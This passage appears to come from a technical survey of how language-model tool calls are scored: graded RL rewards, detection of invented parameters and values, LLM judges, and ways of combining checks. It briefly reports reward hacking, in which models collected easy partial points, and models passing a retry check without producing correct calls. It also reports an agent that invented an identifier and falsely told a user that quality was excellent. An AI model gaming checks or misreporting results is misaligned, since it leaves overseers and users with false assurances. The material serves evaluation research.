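Partial credit also helps to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) designed a graded reward for tool calls in *ToolRL*. The format term is 1 if the output contains the required markers in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness term has three parts:

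- **Tool names:** the number of names that the model's calls and the reference calls share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same fraction for each pair of calls, added up.
- **Values:** one point for each reference argument whose value matches exactly.

The scorer uses the best assignment of calls. It divides the total by the maximum possible, rescales the result to between −3 and 3, and adds the format term, so the reward runs from −3 to 4. For the Blue Door request, the maximum is 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 4 for the values, or 6 in total. D gets 1 for the tool name, 4/5 for the parameter names and 4 for the values. Its 5.8 out of 6 rescales to 2.8, and the format point brings the reward to 3.8.

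Other designs rank the same calls differently. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, give 0.4 for the right function, another 0.3 if the set of parameter names is exactly right, and a final 0.3 if all the values are right too. A call to the wrong function gets nothing. This table leaves out their small format term and assumes that A to G have the required markers:

| Output | Argument F1 | ToolRL reward | MATCH reward |
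|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.857 | 2.75 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.889 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 0.7, or 1 if normalization removes the hyphen |
| G | 0.889 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| H | 0 | −3 | 0 or a penalty |

ToolRL scores the invented phone number and the window seat nearly as high as a perfect call, while MATCH scores them lower than the wrong date. Neither order is obviously right, so whoever writes the reward has to choose one.

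The choice of reward affects what the model learns. Qian and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares four answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. Suppose the four answers are B, D, E and G. An all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. The ToolRL rewards are 3, 3.8, 3 and 3.8, so training makes D and G more likely and B and E less likely. The model learns to get the date right and also to add a phone number. If a later group contains two copies of A and two of D, training makes A more likely, and dividing by the spread makes the gap of 0.2 between them count as much as the earlier gap of 0.8.

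Qian and colleagues compared their reward with three stricter versions, each of which keeps the format term. They trained three small models on 4,000 examples and measured overall accuracy on version 3 of the Berkeley benchmark:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.41% | 22.09% | 33.04% |
| Original graded reward | 46.20% | 44.10% | 52.98% |
| Names must match exactly, values count singly | 40.71% | 39.82% | 52.06% |
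| All arguments of a call must match | 37.65% | 38.62% | 51.36% |
| All calls must match | 36.72% | 35.95% | 51.40% |

The graded reward beat the strictest one by 9.5 and 8.2 points for the two models that started out weakest, but by only 1.6 points for the third. That fits the GRPO arithmetic, since a weak model rarely gets a whole call right and so can learn little from an all-or-nothing reward.

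Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama gained mainly on different kinds of items, which the overall scores don't show. On the benchmark's researcher-written tree-comparison items, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 77.96% with the graded reward and 76.44% with the strictest one. On irrelevance items, where the model should make no call, it scored 56.44% with the graded reward and 12.24% with the strictest. So for this model, partial credit for arguments mainly improved its ability to refrain from calling, which the training data didn't explicitly include. Llama instead gained on the tree-comparison items, from 52.00% to 74.38%, and barely improved on irrelevance items.

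By contrast, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* that partial credit lowered accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 84.82% on the Berkeley benchmark's single-turn items. Giving 0.2 for the right format lowered the score to 83.74%, and giving another 0.2 for the right function name lowered it to 82.58%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learned to collect the easy points without getting the call right.

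The two experiments differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit only for format and function names, which are usually the easy parts, and none for arguments. They also had about 70,000 training examples and a larger model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests why the kind of credit might matter. In its experiments, outputs had to satisfy two constraints. When one was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could teach the model only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach both. The paper also found cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so it doesn't settle which is better.

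Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of reward on the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same 4,000 examples. They tested it on the Berkeley benchmark and on API-Bank, another test of tool calls:

| Reward | API-Bank | Berkeley version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% |
| ToolRL | 64.32% | 57.73% |
| All-or-nothing, with selected examples | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| ToolRL, with selected examples | 65.33% | 60.05% |
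| MATCH, with selected examples | 72.19% | 62.87% |

"Selected examples" means each round of training concentrated on requests of suitable difficulty. With selection, the ToolRL reward's lead over all-or-nothing on API-Bank shrank to half a point, or about three answers out of 600. MATCH led by about 7 points. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to withholding credit when the function is wrong. Under the ToolRL formulas, calling `cancel_table` with the four Blue Door values would lose only the point for the tool name and get a reward of 3, the same as E.

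Graded rewards can leave other gaps. The MATCH reward doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model could make several guesses and get credit for the best. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), one part of the reward checks only that the function and parameter names match the reference, so E would get full marks for that part. Testing with the same formula used in training can't expose these gaps, so the test also needs a strict score.

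### When partial credit is worth giving

Partial credit is most useful for comparing weak models and for calls with many arguments. If a model gets each argument right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* arguments in a call right with probability *q*ⁿ. With ten arguments, a model that gets half of them right has a 0.1% chance of a perfect call, and one that gets 70% right has a 2.8% chance. On 100 test items, that difference in AST accuracy could easily be chance, but argument precision would be about 50% and 70%, which is a clear difference.

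The main objection to partial credit is that software runs a whole call or none of it. E has an F1 of 0.75, but the user has no table on 12 March, just as if the model had also got the party size wrong. F1 also weights every argument equally, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong seating preference.

The objection to partial credit is weaker when a request needs several independent calls. If a user asks for three bookings and gets two, two thirds of the work is done. *UniToolCall* reports a strict score, which is zero if any call in the item is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the share of calls that are right. Neither score gives credit for a call with only some of its arguments right. The flexible score suits separate bookings, but not a chain in which each call needs the result of the one before.

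Partial credit can also encourage guessing. A model that isn't sure whether the user means 12 March or 3 December could ask, but it would then make no call and score 0 on this item, while E, which guesses wrong, scores 0.75. A developer who picks a model by average F1 would favor the one that guesses. *ToolTalk* reports recall and the rate of incorrect actions separately, so a model that asks loses only recall, while E loses recall and also has a higher rate of incorrect actions.

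## Detecting invented functions, parameters and values

D and G each have an argument F1 of 0.889, even though D adds a phone number and G a window seat that the user never mentioned. A scorer that should treat such additions as serious has to look for them directly. Researchers call them hallucinations, but they use the word for four different faults:

| Fault | Example | How a scorer can find it |
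|---|---|---|
| invented function | a call to `reserve_table`, which is not on offer | by rule: look up the name in the list of tools |
| invented parameter | D's `phone` | by rule: look up the name in the schema |
| unsupported value | G's "window seat" | partly by rule, with judgement for the rest |
| unwarranted call | a booking with a made-up date after "Book a table at Blue Door" | by rule if the test records what is missing, otherwise by judgement |

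Published hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare. The parameter hallucination rate in *HammerBench* (2024) counts wrong parameter names, so it would include D but not G. The rate Alkhouli and colleagues report for their CONFETTI benchmark is based on parameter values. Gorilla's rate, described earlier, counts calls that match nothing in a database.

### Functions that are not on offer

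The scorer must check each function name against the list of tools that the model received. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) showed ten models 10 tools from a collection of 100. A call to one of the other 90 names a real function that the model had no reason to know about. Iyer puts such calls in a separate class, and a scorer that checked against all 100 would miss them.

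Iyer wrote prompts meant to provoke errors and ran them in both native and text mode. The models made 34 calls to nonexistent functions in text mode and 3 in native mode, where the provider's interface enforced the schema. Two of the smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, made all three native errors, so enforcement doesn't fully prevent invented calls. Because the prompts were designed to cause mistakes, the counts are a poor guide to how often models invent functions in ordinary use.

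The lookup is harder when an application merges tools from several providers, because two of them may offer functions with the same name, such as `search`. The scorer then has to check the provider and the function together. Iyer counted 154 errors in a test with merged tool lists.

A lookup cannot catch a call to the wrong function if the call fits that function's schema. For example, a call to `cancel_table` instead of `book_table` would pass if both functions have the same parameters.

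### A check in three stages

*RGFC* checks a call against the tool list, the schema and the user's request, without a reference call. It stops at the first stage that fails:

1. **Registry conformance.** The function's name must be in the list of tools that the model received, called the registry.
2. **Structural completeness.** The call must include every required parameter and no undeclared ones.
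3. **Argument grounding.** The user's request must support the values.

If the name fails the first stage, the check measures how close it is to a real one. The score is 0.6 times a spelling similarity plus 0.4 times the share of whole words the two names have in common. A high score suggests a slip, while a low score suggests an invented name. Function names seldom contain spaces, so each usually counts as a single word and the word-overlap term is zero. As a result, `book_tables` scores only about 0.57 against `book_table`.

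The second stage uses three measures:

- required-parameter recall = required parameters in the call / all required parameters
- drift score of an undeclared name = its highest spelling similarity to any declared name, from 0 to 1
- spurious-parameter rate = undeclared names with a drift score below 0.8 / all parameter names in the call

An undeclared name that scores 0.8 or more counts as a misspelling unless the call already contains the declared name it resembles. To pass, a call needs a recall of 1, a spurious-parameter rate of 0 and no misspelled names.

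D has all three required parameters, so its recall is 1. Its `phone` is closest to `notes`, with a similarity of about 0.4, so it counts as invented. The spurious-parameter rate is 1/5, or 0.2, and D fails. The check would report `partysize` as a misspelling, with a drift score of about 0.95, but it would report `people` as an invented parameter because the score compares letters, not meanings.

The paper's text and formula disagree about invented names that extend a real one. If a call includes both `restaurant` and `restaurant_phone`, the second name has a drift score of 0.9, but it isn't a misspelling because the call already contains `restaurant`. The text therefore counts it as spurious, but the formula for the rate counts only names that score below 0.8, so code that follows the formula would miss it. A scorer should use the schema check described earlier to reject undeclared names,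 since it doesn't have this problem, and use the drift score to explain the failure.

The third stage gives each value a score for lack of support:

- 0 if the value appears in the request. Strings must match whole words, ignoring capitals, and numbers must match a number.
- 1 − similarity for any other string, where similarity compares the value with the closest stretch of the request.
- 1 for any other number, if the request contains numerals.
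- No score in other cases.

The call passes only if the scores add up to 0, so the similarity hardly affects the verdict. It mainly determines the correction message. Below 0.6 the value counts as invented, and at 0.6 or above the message is a request for the user's exact wording.

The table applies these formulas to the eight outputs, first with the original request ("Book a table for four at Blue Door on 12 March 2027, outside") and then with one that uses the tool's formats ("Book a table for 4 at Blue Door on 2027-03-12, outdoor").

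| Output | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| A | fails: 3 of 4 values unsupported | passes |
| B | fails: 3 of 4 | passes |
| C | fails: 2 of 3 | passes |
| D | fails: invented parameter | fails: invented parameter |
| E | fails: 3 of 4 | fails: date |
| F | fails: 4 of 4 | fails: restaurant |
| G | fails: 4 of 5 | fails: notes |
| H | fails: no readable call | fails: no readable call |

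With the original request, the check rejects every call, including the correct one, because the user's "four", "12 March 2027" and "outside" don't match `4`, `2027-03-12` and `outdoor` as text. With the reworded request, the check finds the faults in E and G. It still passes B, because the formulas cover parameter names but not types. It also passes C, because a check on the values in a call can't detect a value that the model left out.

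The formulas have two more gaps. A number gets no score if the request contains no numerals, so a party size of 40 would pass for the request "a table for four tomorrow". The pass condition covers only strings and numbers, so an invented list of guest names would also pass.

### What happened with longer tool lists

*RGFC* ran this check on six models, each described as having fewer than 4 billion parameters, with lists of 5 to 3,000 tools. The requests came from the Berkeley benchmark and two other collections, Glaive and Tool-Call-Data. These are the shares of calls that passed all three stages on the first try:

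| Source of requests | Up to 50 tools | 100 tools or more |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 0.626 | 0.091 |
| Glaive | 0.654 | 0.244 |
| Tool-Call-Data | 0.649 | 0.133 |

The fall is steep, but longer lists may not be the whole cause. On two of the three sources, prompts with 100 or more tools averaged exactly 8,192 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads), with no variation. That is a common length limit, and if the software cut the prompts there, some models never saw the right function. The Glaive results fit this explanation, because the pass rate was 0.238 with 100 tools and 0.268 with 3,000. It should have fallen if the models had read all of a list 30 times longer.

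On the Berkeley requests, the single-try pass rates were 0.659 for the function name, 0.558 for the schema and 0.501 for the values. Multiplying them doesn't give the overall pass rate of 0.429, because each rate covers only the calls that reached that stage and is an average over lists of very different lengths. Values had the lowest rate here, but on Tool-Call-Data the schema did (0.481, against 0.608 for values). The values check also rejects correct calls that reword the request, which probably accounts for part of its low rate.

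The researchers then let the models try again, up to a limit of 15 attempts. After each failure the software replied only "No", and it stopped as soon as a call passed.

| Average over all sources | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the three-stage check | 0.438 | 0.586 |
| Grounding score | 0.574 | 0.759 |
| F1 against the reference calls | 0.511 | 0.540 |

The pass rate rose by 0.148 and F1 by only 0.029. A model can satisfy the check without coming any closer to the right call. It can replace an invented function with any function on the list, and `cancel_table` would do as well as `book_table`. It can also copy the user's words. Take this answer to the original Blue Door request:

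```json
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": {"restaurant": "Blue Door", "date": "12 March 2027",
               "party_size": "four", "seating": "outside"}}
```

This call passes all three stages because every value appears in the request, but it breaks the schema three times, so the booking would fail. A model that began with the correct call A and was repeatedly told "No" could end up producing this one.

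When the feedback message named the requirement that the call had missed, instead of just the stage, the pass rate rose further on all three sources, by 0.117 on the Berkeley requests and less on the others. But F1 fell by 0.013 to 0.017 on all three, which is well within the variation between runs. Developers who add a retry loop should therefore measure it with reference calls or by running the calls, because the loop will always look good on the check that drives it.

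Most of the gain also came early. With a limit of five tries the pass rate was 0.617, and with fifteen it was 0.629, while the number of tokens rose from about 15,000 to 39,000 per request. (The second figure should match the 0.586 above and doesn't, so differences of a few points in these results mean little.)

Reference calls can also contain invented values. In one test item, the user asks for a random password without giving a length. The tool requires one, and the reference call uses 12. Nothing in the request supports that number, so a careful model would ask the user for the length, but it would lose credit for doing so. The three-stage check wouldn't flag 12, or even 3, because the request contains no numerals.

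### Letting a language model judge each value

A language model can recognize that "four" means 4. Alkhouli and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the conversation, the model's calls and the tool schemas, and asked it to list the hallucinated parameters. From its answers they calculated:

parameter validity rate = arguments that the judge accepts in calls to the right function / all arguments in calls to the right function

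The hallucination rate is 1 minus this. Calls to the wrong function don't count in either number, so a model that picks the right function only on easy requests has its values judged only on those requests.

The researchers also ran the judge on their own reference calls, which human annotators wrote, and it accepted only 83.1% of the arguments. The last column below roughly corrects for this by dividing each rate by 83.1%. The correction assumes that all the reference arguments are supported, that the judge rejects the models' correct arguments at the same rate, and that it never accepts an invented one.

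| Source of the calls | Validity rate | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.1% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 87% |
| Nova Pro | 68.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% | 75% |
| Nova Micro | 57.9% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 44% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 28% of its arguments by the raw figures and 13% after the correction. Both rates are approximate, because the annotators played both user and agent and may have filled in details that they never wrote into the conversation. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, but the models are old.

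Many of the judge's rejections come from its prompt, which requires each value to be explicitly mentioned in the conversation and gives an airport code as an example of a hallucination. A user who asks for a flight from Perth expects the agent to know the code, so a correct call would lose a point.

*System 1 agents* (2026) corrects its rates by using an independent review of the flagged calls to measure the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. It then multiplies the share of flagged calls by that precision. If a judge flags 10% of calls and 60% of the flags are right, the corrected rate is 6%. This removes false alarms but doesn't count the inventions that the judge missed. Finding those requires reviewing some unflagged calls as well.

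The paper counts the faults separately, which is useful:

| Agent | Calls | Calls with an invented parameter | Calls with an invented value, corrected | Other schema errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning on | 1,266 | 23 | 5.5–5.7% | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, reasoning on | 1,061 | 19 | 8.5–8.8% | 4 |

Invented parameters appeared in about 1.8% of calls for both agents, and invented values were three to five times as common. A scorer that relied on the schema would miss most of the inventions.

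### Correct values that look invented

A value can be right without appearing in the request. Judges' instructions differ on which of these values to accept. The prompt in *CAST* (2026) accepts only values that appear word for word in its allowed sources, which are earlier results, written policies and the tool descriptions. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, instead lists several kinds of value that a judge should not flag. This is how the three sets of instructions would probably treat some common cases:

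| Value in the call | Where it comes from | *CAST* | Alkhouli and colleagues | *EVA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `seating: "indoor"` | the schema's default, with no preference from the user | accept | reject | accept |
| `date: "2027-03-12"` | "tomorrow", written on 11 March | reject | reject | accept |
| `ticker: "AAPL"` | "Apple" | reject | reject | accept |
| `restaurant_id: "r_8812"` | the result of an earlier search | accept | accept, if the judge sees the result | accept |
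| `total: 84` | four meals at 21 each | reject | reject | accept |
| `phone: "555-0100"` | nowhere | reject | reject | reject |

The strict rules reject some correct calls, but they are easier to apply consistently. *EVA-Bench* is stricter where mistakes do lasting harm. It gives a rating of 1 for a made-up value in a call that creates, changes or cancels something, even if the tool runs successfully.

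Ordinary code can settle many of these cases. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sort values by where they come from, using text-matching rules in a fixed order. The function below is a simplified version:

```python
import calendar, re
from datetime import datetime, timedelta

MONTHS = "|".join(calendar.month_name[1:])
DIGITS = {"two": "2", "three": "3", "four": "4", "five": "5", "six": "6"}

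def found(value, text):
    pattern = r"(?<!\w)(?<!\d\.)" + re.escape(str(value)) + r"(?!\w|\.\d)"
    return re.search(pattern, text, re.IGNORECASE) is not None

def reformat(text, today):
    def to_iso(match):
        return datetime.strptime(match[0], "%d %B %Y").date().isoformat()
    text = re.sub(rf"\d{{1,2}} (?:{MONTHS}) \d{{4}}", to_iso, text)
    text = text.replace("tomorrow", (today + timedelta(days=1)).isoformat())
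    for word, digit in DIGITS.items():
        text = re.sub(rf"\b{word}\b", digit, text)
    return text

def trace(field, value, tool, request, results, today):
    rules = tool["parameters"]["properties"][field]
    if found(value, request):
        return "request"
    if any(found(value, result) for result in results):
        return "earlier result"
    if found(value, reformat(request, today)):
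        return "request, reformatted"
    if "default" in rules and value == rules["default"]:
        return "default"
    return "no source"
```

`found` must match only whole values, so that 10 doesn't match 2010 or 10.5. `today` must be the date of the conversation, not of the scoring run, or every "tomorrow" will be marked wrong if scoring runs a day later. Ticker symbols also need a table that maps each company name to one or more symbols, since some companies have several.

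Call D fails the schema check and call H doesn't parse, which leaves six calls with 24 arguments. The function finds a source for 16 of them. The other eight are E's date, F's restaurant, G's notes, and the word "outdoor" in five calls, which has no match because the user wrote "outside". Only those eight need a judge, and for five of them the judge only has to decide whether "outdoor" means the same as "outside", which is easy.

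A value without a source deserves a closer look, but it shouldn't count as a failure for that reason alone. In a set of financial queries, Ma and colleagues found that 45% of the values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of the values that appeared in the text shown to the judge.

Finding a source doesn't prove a value right either. If the user writes "12 March" and the model books a table for 12, the function reports that the number comes from the request. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) found that 73.2% of the supported values in its main test set appeared in the preceding conversation, but so did 51.1% of the invented ones, often because the model had combined unrelated pieces of the conversation. A value can also be only partly supported. If a user says "2 PM" and the tool requires a full date and time, the model may copy the time and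 make up the date.

Identifiers are worth tracing with particular care because a wrong one may produce no error. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent for factory data was asked about faults at a bonding station and invented a plausible identifier for it. The query found no rows, and the agent told the user that quality was excellent. Across 72 calls with free-text parameters, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. If the agent should have looked up an identifier first, a scorer can require that identifier to appear in an earlier result.

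### Why judges reject defaults and old results

Ma and colleagues tested seven judges, of which five were language models and two were models that return only a probability. To compare them fairly, they set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. The judges accepted correct defaults less often than correct values visible in the conversation, by 14 to 51 percentage points depending on the judge. The schema given to the judge stated each default, and the defaults were right about as often as the visible values (77% and 75%), so there was no good reason to accept them less often.

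The gap was wider for values from earlier tool results, at 56 to 81 points. The researchers had cut each result to its first 1,000 characters, as many deployed systems do, and the right identifier often appeared after the cutoff. When three judges then read the whole history, the gap narrowed by 38 to 63 points. A scorer that shortens the history to save money will mark some correct calls as wrong.

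Judges also tend to accept a wrong value if it appears in the text they are given. In one experiment, researchers added passages from the history that mentioned the value being tested. Three of the four judges then each accepted 28 to 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 2. Asking a judge to find evidence for a value can cause the same mistake, because a search for "12" will find "12 March".

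Their remedy is to work out the expected value first. One model reads the full history and the schema without seeing the call, and writes down what each argument should be and why. The judge then compares the call with that note. On a travel-booking benchmark, this raised the AUROC of the Qwen3.8-27B judge from 78.9 to 95.1. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50. When the first model could see the call, it named the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

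The judge's accuracy then depends on the note. When the researchers replaced the right value in the note with a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks. The note also gives only one value, so the judge may reject another that is equally good.

### Calls with a missing detail or no suitable tool

If a user says only "Book a table at Blue Door", any date in the call is invented. Deciding whether a value is invented takes judgement in a live conversation, but a test can use a fixed rule. The test author removes a detail from the request and records which one, and any value the model gives for that parameter counts as invented.

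Vijayvargiya and Lokesh detect invented values over whole conversations. A language model plays a user who reveals a goal bit by bit and keeps a hidden checklist, marking each detail 1 if it has been given and 0 if it hasn't. If the agent fills in a parameter still marked 0, the test flags the call. These labels agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time, and a person corrected the labels in the test sets. Of 303 calls by Qwen3-4B, a small model, 35.0% had the right tool but an unsupported value. The simulated user withheld details on purpose, so the rate in normal use would be lower.

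The researchers also trained a judge of similar size to find these calls from the text alone. It caught 58.5% of them, and 85.7% of its flags were right. An add-on that reads the model's internal states as it writes the call caught 84.9%, and 89.1% of its flags were right. When the message named the invented parameter, the agent went on to succeed in 37.0% of the conversations in which the add-on had blocked a call, compared with 23.9% when the message gave no details.

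*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests the same decision with 3,652 multiple-choice questions built from the Berkeley data. Each question offers four replies: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model can't help, and a direct answer, which is always made up. In 1,062 questions, a language model rewrote the request to leave out one required detail, so the follow-up question is correct. In 1,295, the tools can't answer the request, so the correct reply is that the model can't help. The tested model's choice is the reply it gives the highest probability.

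For 258 of the questions, the model received no tools at all. These are the shares in which it still chose a tool call:

| Model | Chose a call with no tools on offer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 9.0% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 19% |
| The same model, also trained to prefer the right reply | 1.2% |

The extra training didn't make the last model worse at ordinary calls. Its score on the Berkeley tree-comparison items was 62.2% before and 62.5% after. The models date from 2024, and the format measures which prepared reply a model assigns the highest probability, which may differ from what it would write. Greater size didn't solve the problem among these models, since Qwen 2.5 scored 23% with both 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

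Other benchmarks check the model's own output. *Phare* (2025) adds or removes information in requests, and a program looks for missing, extra or wrongly inferred arguments. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models with no tools and with a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. It counts both misusing the calculator and inventing a weather tool as hallucinations.

A model that asks for missing information can still ask poor questions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives a judge the withheld details and the questions a good agent would have asked. The judge rates the agent from 1, for going ahead with guesses or placeholders, to 5, for getting every missing value efficiently and using it correctly. Unlike a count of abstentions, this scale separates an agent that asks "Which date, and for how many people?" from one that asks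 whether the user likes seafood.

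## Combining the checks into one score

The checks above give several results for each call, but people choosing between models usually want one number. The rule for combining the results can change which model scores higher, even if every check is correct.

### Four rules for the eight outputs

Suppose a scorer runs six checks on each output and gives a mark from 0 to 1 for each:

- format: 1 if the output parses
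- function: 1 if the function name is right
- schema: 1 if the call is schema-valid
- types: the share of declared arguments in the call that have the right type
- names: the F1 of the argument names against the reference
- values: the share of the reference's arguments that the call gives with the right value, using the Berkeley rules for comparing strings

The simplest rule is a plain average of the six marks.

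| Output | Format | Function | Schema | Types | Names | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.75 | 0.935 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.815 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.958 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.981 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

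E books the wrong day and scores 0.958, while D, whose only fault is an extra field, scores 0.815. B scores lowest of the calls that parse, even though its fault, putting the right number in quotation marks, is probably the easiest to fix.

E scores well partly because five of the six checks can't detect its wrong date. The date is one of four arguments in the sixth check, so getting it wrong lowers the score by 1/24. If the developer added a seventh check that every readable call passes, E's score would rise to 0.964 and the customer would still have the wrong booking. Averaging has the same effect across a whole test set. A model that averages 99%, 98%, 97%, 99% and 95% on the first five checks and 60% on values has an overall average of 91.3%. If its score for values halved to 30%, the overall average would still be 86.3%.

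D and B score badly because the checks overlap. The schema covers types and field names, so the scorer penalizes D's phone number under both schema and names, and B's quoted "4" under schema, types and values. It penalizes E's date only once. Without the schema check in the average, D gets 0.978, E gets 0.95 and B gets 0.9, so D moves ahead of E.

A weighted average multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The weights in the next table are 0.5 for values, 0.15 each for function and names, 0.1 for schema, and 0.05 each for format and types. The table also shows an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 only if all six marks are 1, and a cascade, which stops at the first failure.

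| Output | Plain average | Weighted average | All-or-nothing | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| B | 0.75 | 0.763 | 0 | stops at the schema |
| C | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0 | stops at the reference |
| D | 0.815 | 0.883 | 0 | stops at the schema |
| E | 0.958 | 0.875 | 0 | stops at the reference |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| G | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0 | stops at the reference |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | stops at parsing |
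| All | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights put D just above E, but E still gets 0.875. No choice of weights for these six checks can bring E below 0.75, its lowest score on any check, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest input. To score E as a failure, the scorer has to treat the date differently from the other arguments. One way is to add a gate that gives the call 0 if the restaurant, date or party size is wrong, and allows partial credit only for the remaining checks. Under that rule, C keeps most of its score and E gets 0. Someone who knows the product has to decide which arguments belong in the gate.

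The all-or-nothing score has the clearest meaning of the four, since it is the share of outputs that were entirely right. Benchmarks also apply the rule to larger units. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), ACEBench has a measure that credits a conversational turn only when every call in it is correct. The drawback is that a score of 25% doesn't help locate the faults.

A cascade gives the same 25% and also records where each output failed. *RGFC*'s three-stage check is one example. Seven of the eight outputs parse, all seven name the right function, five of those seven satisfy the schema, and two of those five match the reference. The stage rates are 87.5%, 100%, 71.4% and 40%, which multiply to 25%. Multiplying them works only if all the rates come from the same outputs and each stage counts only the outputs that passed the one before. The later rates therefore describe a selected group.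 If a developer fixed every schema fault, B and D would reach the last stage, and the 40% there would change even if the model had become no better at choosing argument values.

### A judge that spreads its low marks

Counting a fault several times can also be deliberate. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, describe software from Apple that writes test scenarios from tool descriptions, including the calls that an agent should make. A language model then judges those calls on four dimensions:

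- usage, meaning whether the request needed a tool
- selection of the tools
- order of the calls, which the judge skips if there is only one
- arguments

The arguments mark is an average of six marks: completeness, names, values, types, formats, and relevancy, which covers extra parameters. Under the judge's prompt, a wrong parameter name or a missing required parameter should bring the marks for values, types and formats down to nearly zero, and a badly wrong value should do the same to types, formats and relevancy.

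Under these instructions, E should lose four of the six argument marks for its date, even though the date has the right type and format. If the judge gives zeros for those four, the arguments mark is 2/6, and the call scores (1 + 1 + 0.333) / 3 = 0.778. Without the linking rule, E would lose only the mark for values and score 0.944, so a plain average would understate a serious error.

The rule makes the diagnosis less clear, because a low mark for types may mean only that a value was wrong. The published counts also suggest that the rule rarely applied in full. The judge took marks off for values in 240 records but for types in only 46, so the full chain of deductions can have followed in at most 46 of the 240. In the rest, the judge either treated the value as only slightly wrong or didn't follow the instruction. The judge also applied completeness loosely. Completeness covers required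 parameters, yet the judge took marks off when a call to the Redis database left out an optional expiry time. A judge may not follow a rule in its prompt, so if the rule must hold, the scorer should apply it in code after the judge has given its marks.

The four dimensions also differ greatly in difficulty. Of the 391 records, 98% got full marks for usage and 42% for arguments, so the usage mark lifts nearly every average by the same amount. Karumuri and colleagues recalculated the scores with two harsher rules:

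| Rule for combining the four dimensions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| arithmetic mean | 0.911 |
| harmonic mean, which low marks pull down more | 0.851 |
| lowest of the four | 0.781 |

The same calls score 13 points lower in the last row than in the first, so a figure like "0.91 for tool calling" means little without the rule that produced it. The ranking of the seven tool sets hardly changed. The harmonic mean swapped the bottom two, and taking the lowest mark swapped the second and third. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little when comparing the rankings of group averages like these, which each cover between 35 and 98 records. It matters more for individual calls, where even the plain and weighted averages rank D and E differently.

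### Rates over calls and rates over requests

Suppose two models each get 100 requests that need a call. The first makes 50 calls, of which 48 are valid. The second makes 100, of which 90 are valid.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls / calls made | 48 of 50 (96%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Valid calls / requests that needed one | 48 of 100 (48%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Dividing by the number of calls made favors the model that made no call for half its users. Moonshot AI's schema accuracy uses this denominator, so a host that made few calls could rank above one that made more valid calls. As a headline score, a rate over calls made rewards a model for avoiding difficult cases, but it is still useful for finding faults because it distinguishes a model that writes bad calls from one that writes too few.

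Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in PluginEval by scoring whole requests. Their test set has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 need a call and 500 don't. A request that needs a call counts as a success only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments, so doing half the job earns nothing. Each failure then gets exactly one label:

- a missed call, if a required tool is absent
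- a parameter error, if the tools are right and an argument is wrong, with subtypes for dates and times, missing arguments and other wrong values
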